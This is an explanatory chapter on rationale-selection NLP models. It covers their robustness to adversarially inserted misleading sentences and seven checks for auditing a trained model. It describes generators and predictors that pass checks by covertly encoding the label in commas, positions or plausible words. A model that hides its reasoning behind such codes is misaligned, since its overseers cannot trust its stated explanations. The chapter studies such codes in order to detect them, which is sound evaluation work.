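Selection can improve predictions when most of a text is irrelevant. Lei and colleagues tested this on AskUbuntu, where users often bury their question in error messages and descriptions of their computer. Their network turns each question into a vector and learns from 16,000 pairs of questions that users had marked as similar. For each query, it ranks 20 candidate questions by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The development and test sets together contain 400 queries.

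The table gives mean average precision on the development and test sets.

| Text used | Share of words | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body only | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent generator | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent generator | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Recurrent generator | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Recurrent generator | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

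On the test set, three of the four rationale models score 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than the model that reads the full question body, and the fourth scores slightly lower. Lei and colleagues describe their best result as close to that of the model that reads only the title. This is true on the development set, but on the test set the title model scores 4.4 points higher.

The comparison with the body is also not quite fair. The generator evidently reads both the title and the body, since the shares for the two add up to 100% and Lei and colleagues remark that it does not always pick words from the title. The body-only baseline excludes the title, which is the most useful part of the question, so some of the gain may come from title words. Without a baseline that reads both, the experiment supports only the claim that a selected tenth of a question can replace its long description.

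### Misleading text

A rationale model can leave out a misleading sentence that a full-text classifier has to process. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence, either random words or an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, scores fell by only one or two points, with or without a rationale. The harder test used sentences written to mislead, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review.

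All the models in the table use BERT. Each cell gives the score before and after the addition, in accuracy or, for SQuAD, F1.

| Task | Full text | KL model | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer: appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
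| Hotel: cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Under attack, the rationale models lose fewer points than the full-text classifier on four of the five tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they are generally more robust on those tasks. But they don't always end up with a better score. On SQuAD, both rationale models still score below the full-text classifier after the attack because they started much lower. On MultiRC, all three end up almost equal.

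On FEVER, the KL model is 2.9 points less accurate on ordinary texts and 4.7 points more accurate on texts manipulated to contain a misleading sentence, so it is more accurate overall only if more than 38% of the texts contain such a sentence. On MultiRC, that threshold is 90%. Beer reviews are the only dataset where the model protects against misleading sentences without losing accuracy on ordinary texts.

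The benefit depends on whether the generator ignores the misleading words. In added sentences about tea, the beer model selected the adjective "horrible" or "fabulous" 20.5% of the time. In sentences about a car, the hotel model selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5% of the time, and "old" or "new" half the time. On SQuAD, the position of the misleading sentence also mattered. The KL model's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first.

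Training on human rationales does not make the models more robust. On FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, it raised the KL model's scores on ordinary texts, but the model's scores on manipulated texts stayed about the same or fell slightly. The supervised generator found more of the evidence but also selected more of the misleading sentences. On MultiRC it selected 58.7% of them, compared with 35.8% without supervision.

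Chen and colleagues tried a remedy that worked better and took fewer resources. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the generator for selecting them. On FEVER, this raised the KL model's accuracy on manipulated texts from 82.6% to 87.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary texts stayed almost the same, at 87.6%. The model selected the evidence without the misleading sentence in 65% of manipulated texts, up from 32%.

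These scores measure only the predictions, but a rationale can change while the prediction stays the same. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes trigger words that make existing models select spurious text without changing the predicted label. Training on manipulated examples from Movies and MultiRC, which is meant to protect the prediction, did not make the rationales significantly more stable.

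## Checking and reporting a trained model

A rationale model can predict accurately from a single comma, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of its rationales. The seven checks below are roughly in order of increasing effort. The order matters because if the predictor has access to words that should be hidden, every later result is meaningless. Training can fail with one seed and succeed with another, so each trained model needs at least the checks that take little effort.

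### 1. Change the hidden words

To check that hidden words don't affect the predictor, the tester runs the generator once on each test text and stores the mask. The tester then replaces every hidden word with a random word and runs the predictor on the altered text with the stored mask. The output should stay the same up to rounding error, about a millionth. Any larger change is a failure, usually because the predictor receives word vectors that already contain information from the surrounding words.

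Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has to be off during the test because it changes the output by itself. In a transformer, each replacement needs as many word pieces as the original word, or later words shift position. The test should not replace a word with a gate of 0.01, because that word is not fully hidden from the predictor. It also helps to change some selected words. If the output doesn't change even then, the script is probably not altering the predictor's input.

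*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common claim that unselected input is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. The test can support this only for a fixed mask, since unselected words may still influence what the generator selects. The test also keeps text length constant, so it cannot detect whether the predictor uses length.

### 2. Plot the selection rates

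Researchers should compute the selection rate of every test text, counting each word with a non-zero mask entry as selected, as Guerreiro and Martins do. For each label separately, they should report the mean, median, and 10th and 90th percentiles of these rates, along with the number of empty and complete selections.

Published tables rarely show how the selection rate varies between examples. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the mean rate and its standard deviation over five seeds. A model that selects 10% of every review would look the same in such a table as one that selects all of one review in ten and nothing from the others. A large spread over seeds can still be a sign of failed training. On beer palate, a design trained with added noise selected 8.3% of the words with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and its token F1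 was 23.1 with a standard deviation of 18.6, so at least one seed probably went badly wrong.

A rationale that includes the whole text explains nothing, and an empty one leaves the predictor to give its default answer. More than a handful of either is a failure. It is also a failure if the amount of text selected differs greatly between labels, because the predictor can then infer the label from that amount. A healthy distribution of selection lengths does not show which words the model selected.

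### 3. Compare with cheap selections of the same length

If the model selects k words from a text, k random words and the first k words can serve as baselines. Each baseline needs a newly trained predictor, since the original predictor was not trained on such input. A classifier trained on the full text shows what accuracy is achievable when all the words are available.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, by Yu and colleagues, includes such a comparison for beer appearance. The two labels are balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

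| Predictor's input | 10% of words | 20% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 72.3 |
| Rationales from Lei and colleagues' design | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Full text, for reference | 87.6 | 87.6 |

A random tenth of the words gives accuracy almost 16 points above guessing. At both lengths, the joint model closes about three quarters of the accuracy gap between random words and the full text. That fraction is easier to interpret than the accuracy alone.

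Random selections should also have as many separate phrases as the model's. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of 100 film reviews from extracts. The participants judged 84% correctly from one random span but only 65% from the same number of scattered random words. From spans chosen by Lei and colleagues' model they judged 88% correctly, which is 23 reviews more than from scattered words but only four more than from a random span.

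The first k words are a strong baseline when writers cover topics in a fixed order. Beer reviews usually begin with appearance, so this baseline should do well on appearance and badly on palate.

A model has failed if it does not clearly beat the better of these baselines. If it does, the generator is passing useful information to the predictor, but that information may be a code for the label.

### 4. Change the predictor, then the input

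One way to check a trained model is to freeze its generator and train a new predictor from scratch on the generator's rationales. If the new predictor is much more accurate than the original, the original was badly trained and should be replaced. If the new one is much less accurate, the original was using something that the exported rationales lack, such as the exact values of fractional gates.

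The next check is to run the original predictor on the text that annotators marked. Its accuracy should be about as high as on the generator's rationales. If accuracy falls towards chance, the predictor has learned to use something other than the evidence.

Liu and colleagues found failures of this kind when they gave full hotel reviews to predictors trained on rationales. The service predictor correctly classified 1.0% of the favourable reviews and the cleanliness predictor none, although both predicted well from their rationales. Full reviews are much longer than rationales, which may explain some of these failures. Marked passages are closer in length to rationales, so they make a fairer test.

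In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues replaced a varying share of the marked words in beer reviews with random words from the rest of the same review. Accuracy on aroma rose with the share of marked words kept, but the gains slowed once about 60% were kept. A predictor that uses the evidence should show this rise, so a flat curve would be a failure. Because the gains slow, an accurate prediction does not establish that the rationale is complete.

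Passing both tests does not show that the generator selects good rationales. The new predictor can learn a code as easily as the old one did, and even if a predictor handles marked text properly, its generator may never give it any.

### 5. Look for a selection that encodes the label

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a generator and predictor can use punctuation as a code. In a constructed version of this example, the generator distinguishes favourable reviews from the others with 90% accuracy. It selects one comma from each review it considers favourable and one full stop from each of the others. The predictor learns to translate these marks into labels, so it is also right 90% of the time.

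This model would pass most of the earlier checks. Changing the hidden words has no effect, every review has exactly one selected token, and a random token would predict far worse. A new predictor trained on the commas and full stops would also reach 90%. Only reading the marked text would show that the original predictor relies on punctuation and has never learned to use words such as "stale". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a generator that encodes the label by position, selecting the first word for one label and the last word for the other.

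The first check is to list the most frequently selected words for each label, since a comma that dominates one list is easy to spot. To check for position codes, one can train a classifier on the mask alone, as Jacovi and Goldberg did, and compare its accuracy with guessing.

A more direct test is to select one comma by hand from an unfavourable review and run the predictor on that selection. If it outputs "favourable", the comma is acting as a signal rather than as evidence, because nearly every review contains one. It is much harder to produce a wrong prediction this way by selecting real evidence, since few favourable reviews contain a word like "stale".

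A final check is to train a classifier on the words the model left out. Deleting the selected words is better than zeroing them, because zeroing leaves gaps that the classifier may use to predict the label. If the rationale contains the evidence, removing it should lower accuracy more than removing the same number of random words.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports this test on sentences about a beer's appearance, with about eight words selected. One of its generators first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words, which makes a code especially easy to learn.

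| Method | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Generator that knows the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same generator, trained with an adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

In the third row, the generator left nearly all of the evidence out of its rationale, since the remaining words still give 85.8%, more than after removing random words. The first column alone doesn't reveal this problem, because its score is excellent compared with the full-text classifier's 87.1%.

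The adversary in the last row is the remedy proposed by Yu and colleagues, a complement predictor that reads only the unselected text. The generator's objective includes the penalty

max(0, Lₚ − L꜀ + h)

where Lₚ is the ordinary predictor's loss, L꜀ is the complement predictor's loss and h is a margin. In the comma example, the complement predictor still has almost the whole review. If both losses are 0.30 and h is 0.20, the penalty is 0.20. Selecting real evidence might raise L꜀ to 0.55, and the penalty would disappear.

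In the table, the adversary lowers accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers accuracy from the unselected words to 73.6%. The second figure is still far above 50% because the text repeats its evidence, and eight words cannot include all of it. It is therefore more useful to compare this figure with the accuracy after random removal than with a fixed threshold.

Chang and colleagues use a different adversary. To find evidence for the label "favourable", one generator selects words from favourable reviews and another from unfavourable ones, and a discriminator is trained to tell the two selections apart. If the first generator selects a comma, the second can select one too, so the first does better with words that unfavourable reviews seldom contain. The proof assumes that words occur independently. The method needs a candidate label before it selects anything, so it does not replace a classifier.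 According to figures that Liu and colleagues quote, the method raised token F1 from 56.2 to 59.9 on appearance but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 on aroma.

None of these tests rules out a code written in plausible words, such as that of Zheng and colleagues' disguised model.

### 6. Look for words that merely correlate with the label

Ratings for a beer's smell and appearance are correlated, so a smell word such as "stale" can help predict the appearance rating. One way to check whether a rationale model relies on this correlation is to test it on reviews in which the two ratings disagree. It does if its accuracy drops much more on these reviews than a full-text classifier's does, or if many of the words it selects concern smell. This check covers only the correlations that someone thought to test.

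The ordinary training objective does not exclude such words. Minimizing the prediction loss approximates the maximum mutual information criterion, which selects the text that carries the most information about the label. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) points out that this criterion is prone to presenting spurious correlations as explanations.

An example in Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how remarks on a beer's taste can help predict its appearance rating. Half of all beers come from a reputable brand. Remarks on taste are favourable for 90% of reputable beers and 10% of the others, and the same holds for remarks on appearance. The appearance rating agrees with the remarks on appearance 90% of the time and does not depend directly on taste. Yet if the taste remarks are favourable, the appearance remarks are too with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The appearance rating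 is then good with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756, compared with 0.5 when nothing is known about the beer.

These probabilities are enough to compare three training criteria. The last two columns give average KL divergences, in nats, between predictions.

| Words selected | Prediction loss | Full text against selected words | Full text against remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
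| Taste | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 |

Selecting the appearance words gives the lowest prediction loss, so a perfect search would choose them. But training moves in small steps. A generator that starts by selecting filler words can reduce the loss by switching to taste words, and interlocking can then keep it there. In real reviews, the remark on appearance may also be vague or missing, in which case taste words improve even the best possible prediction.

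*Invariant Rationalization* adds a constraint that the relation between rationale and label should hold across different parts of the data, called environments. To divide the data suitably, someone must already know something about the unwanted correlation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, minimize the label information that the rest of the text adds once the rationale is known. In practice, they reduce the divergence in the third column of the table. Text about taste still gives a lower divergence than filler, so training can still lead the generator to select taste.

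The 2024 paper instead maximizes the divergence in the last column. It trains the predictor on full texts and on texts with the selection removed, and trains the generator to make the predictor's outputs for the two differ as much as possible. Removing taste words changes the ideal prediction no more than removing filler or a comma, so selecting any of these does not increase the divergence.

Liu and colleagues tested the criterion on six review datasets, using beer reviews with their original correlations. The table gives token F1 at a selection rate of about 10%, averaged over five seeds.

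| Dataset | Lei and colleagues' design | 2023 criterion | 2024 criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer: aroma | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer: palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel: location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel: service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

The new criterion scores 10.4 points higher than the 2023 criterion on palate and between 0.7 and 2.3 points higher elsewhere. Across three selection rates, it has the highest score in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is hotel cleanliness at 10%, where the design trained with added noise scores 37.6 and the new criterion scores 36.6, although the paper's table marks 36.6 as the best result.

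The results tables contain no accuracy figures, and the predictor never trains on the rationales. Anyone using the criterion would have to train a new predictor on the selections, as in the fourth check, and accept whatever accuracy it reaches. The argument also assumes that the rating depends only on the words about appearance, which is false when a reviewer gives a beer an extra star for its looks because it tastes good.

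*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) replaces the same criterion for a different reason. The criterion gives the generator little incentive to complete a rationale. Suppose a review contains two favourable phrases, and each adds 3 to the logit of the correct label. The loss is 0.69 with neither phrase, 0.049 with one and 0.002 with both, so adding the second phrase barely reduces the loss.

The paper therefore trains the generator to maximize the norm, or length, of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selected words. Networks tend to produce long vectors for features they have learned to use and short ones for unfamiliar input. The predictor still trains on the prediction loss. These are the results with recurrent encoders and a selection rate of about 15%, again over five seeds:

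| Dataset | Accuracy, prediction loss | Accuracy, norm | Token F1, prediction loss | Token F1, norm | Token F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 78.2 | 82.3 | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: aroma | 81.7 | 86.9 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 96.5 | 97.4 | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 97.2 | 97.4 | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combined objective works best on all four datasets and is easy to add to an existing model. But the norm measures whatever the predictor has learned to use, so if the predictor relies on "stale" to judge appearance, "stale" should also produce a long vector. The norm addresses incomplete rationales, and a builder worried about correlated words would do better to start with the 2024 criterion or the training data.

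### 7. Compare with human annotations

An evaluation should report precision, recall and token F1, along with the selection rate and the share of words that annotators marked. Precision close to that share is a failure, because selecting words at random would achieve it. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, randomly selected words had a precision of 17.8% where annotators had marked about 18% of the words.

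Sentence-level marks lower the recall of word-level selections, so token F1 should be read against the highest score possible. If the model selects a share s of the words and annotators marked a share a, the highest possible token F1 is roughly

2 · min(s, a) / (s + a)

For beer appearance, a is 18.5%. The scores in the 2024 paper follow this limit closely:

| Selection rate | Highest possible F1 | Lei and colleagues' design | 2024 criterion |
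|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 96 | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| 30% | 76 | 70.3 | 73.5 |

An F1 score of 65.7 at a 10% selection rate is close to the highest possible at that rate, while 84.1 at 20% leaves more room for improvement. When models have different selection rates, differences in their F1 scores mostly reflect the difference in rates.

The beer annotations for appearance are also unbalanced. In the version that the 2024 paper uses, 923 reviews are favourable and only 13 are unfavourable, so a model could select irrelevant text from every unfavourable review and barely lower its score. The hotel annotations are balanced but cover only 200 reviews per aspect.

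For a new task, it is better to have two people mark phrases in a couple of hundred texts with balanced labels, and to keep those texts out of model selection. Liu and colleagues picked the best results of their reimplemented baselines by test-set F1, to make up for possibly imperfect tuning. That is generous to competing models, but selecting one's own model the same way would inflate its score.

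High agreement is evidence that the rationales are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

### A sample report

The following report is for an invented model that predicts whether a hotel review rates the service as good or bad. Where the table gives no range, the figure comes from the seed with the median accuracy. Accuracies are in percent.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Data | 12,000 training and 2,000 test reviews, balanced labels |
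| Model | recurrent encoders, HardKuma gates, rounded to 0 or 1 at test time |
| Checkpoint | best validation accuracy with a selection rate of 10–14% |
| Accuracy, five seeds | 88 (86–89) |
| Full-text classifier, five seeds | 92 (91–93) |
| Random phrases; first k words | 71; 69 |
| Largest change in probability after changing hidden words | 0.0000002 |
| Selection rate | mean 12%, median 11%, 10th to 90th percentile 6–19% |
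| Mean selection rate by label | good 12%, bad 12% |
| Empty; complete selections | 8; 0 |
| New predictor on frozen rationales | 89 |
| Original predictor on human-marked text | 90 |
| Classifier given only the mask | 53 |
| Classifier given the unselected words | 80 |
| The same after removing random phrases | 91 |
| Most frequent selected words | "staff", "rude", "helpful", "dirty", "spotless" |
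| 300 reviews where service and cleanliness ratings disagree | 74 (full-text classifier: 84) |
| Selected words about cleanliness | 25% |
| Agreement with marked phrases, 200 reviews | precision 58, recall 70, token F1 63 |
| Token F1 of random words; highest possible | 11; 91 |

The predictor ignores hidden words. The selected phrases close about four fifths of the accuracy gap between random phrases and the full text, but accuracy is still four points lower than with the full text. The mask alone predicts the label poorly, and removing the rationale lowers a classifier's accuracy far more than removing random phrases does, so there is no sign that the generator passes the label to the predictor through a simple code.

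When the service and cleanliness ratings disagree, the model's accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 8 for the full-text classifier, and a quarter of the words it selects are about cleanliness. The model's owner can therefore present its rationales as the text behind each prediction, but not as the guest's reasons for the service rating. To support the second claim, the owner should retrain the model on reviews chosen so that the two ratings are less correlated, then repeat all seven checks.
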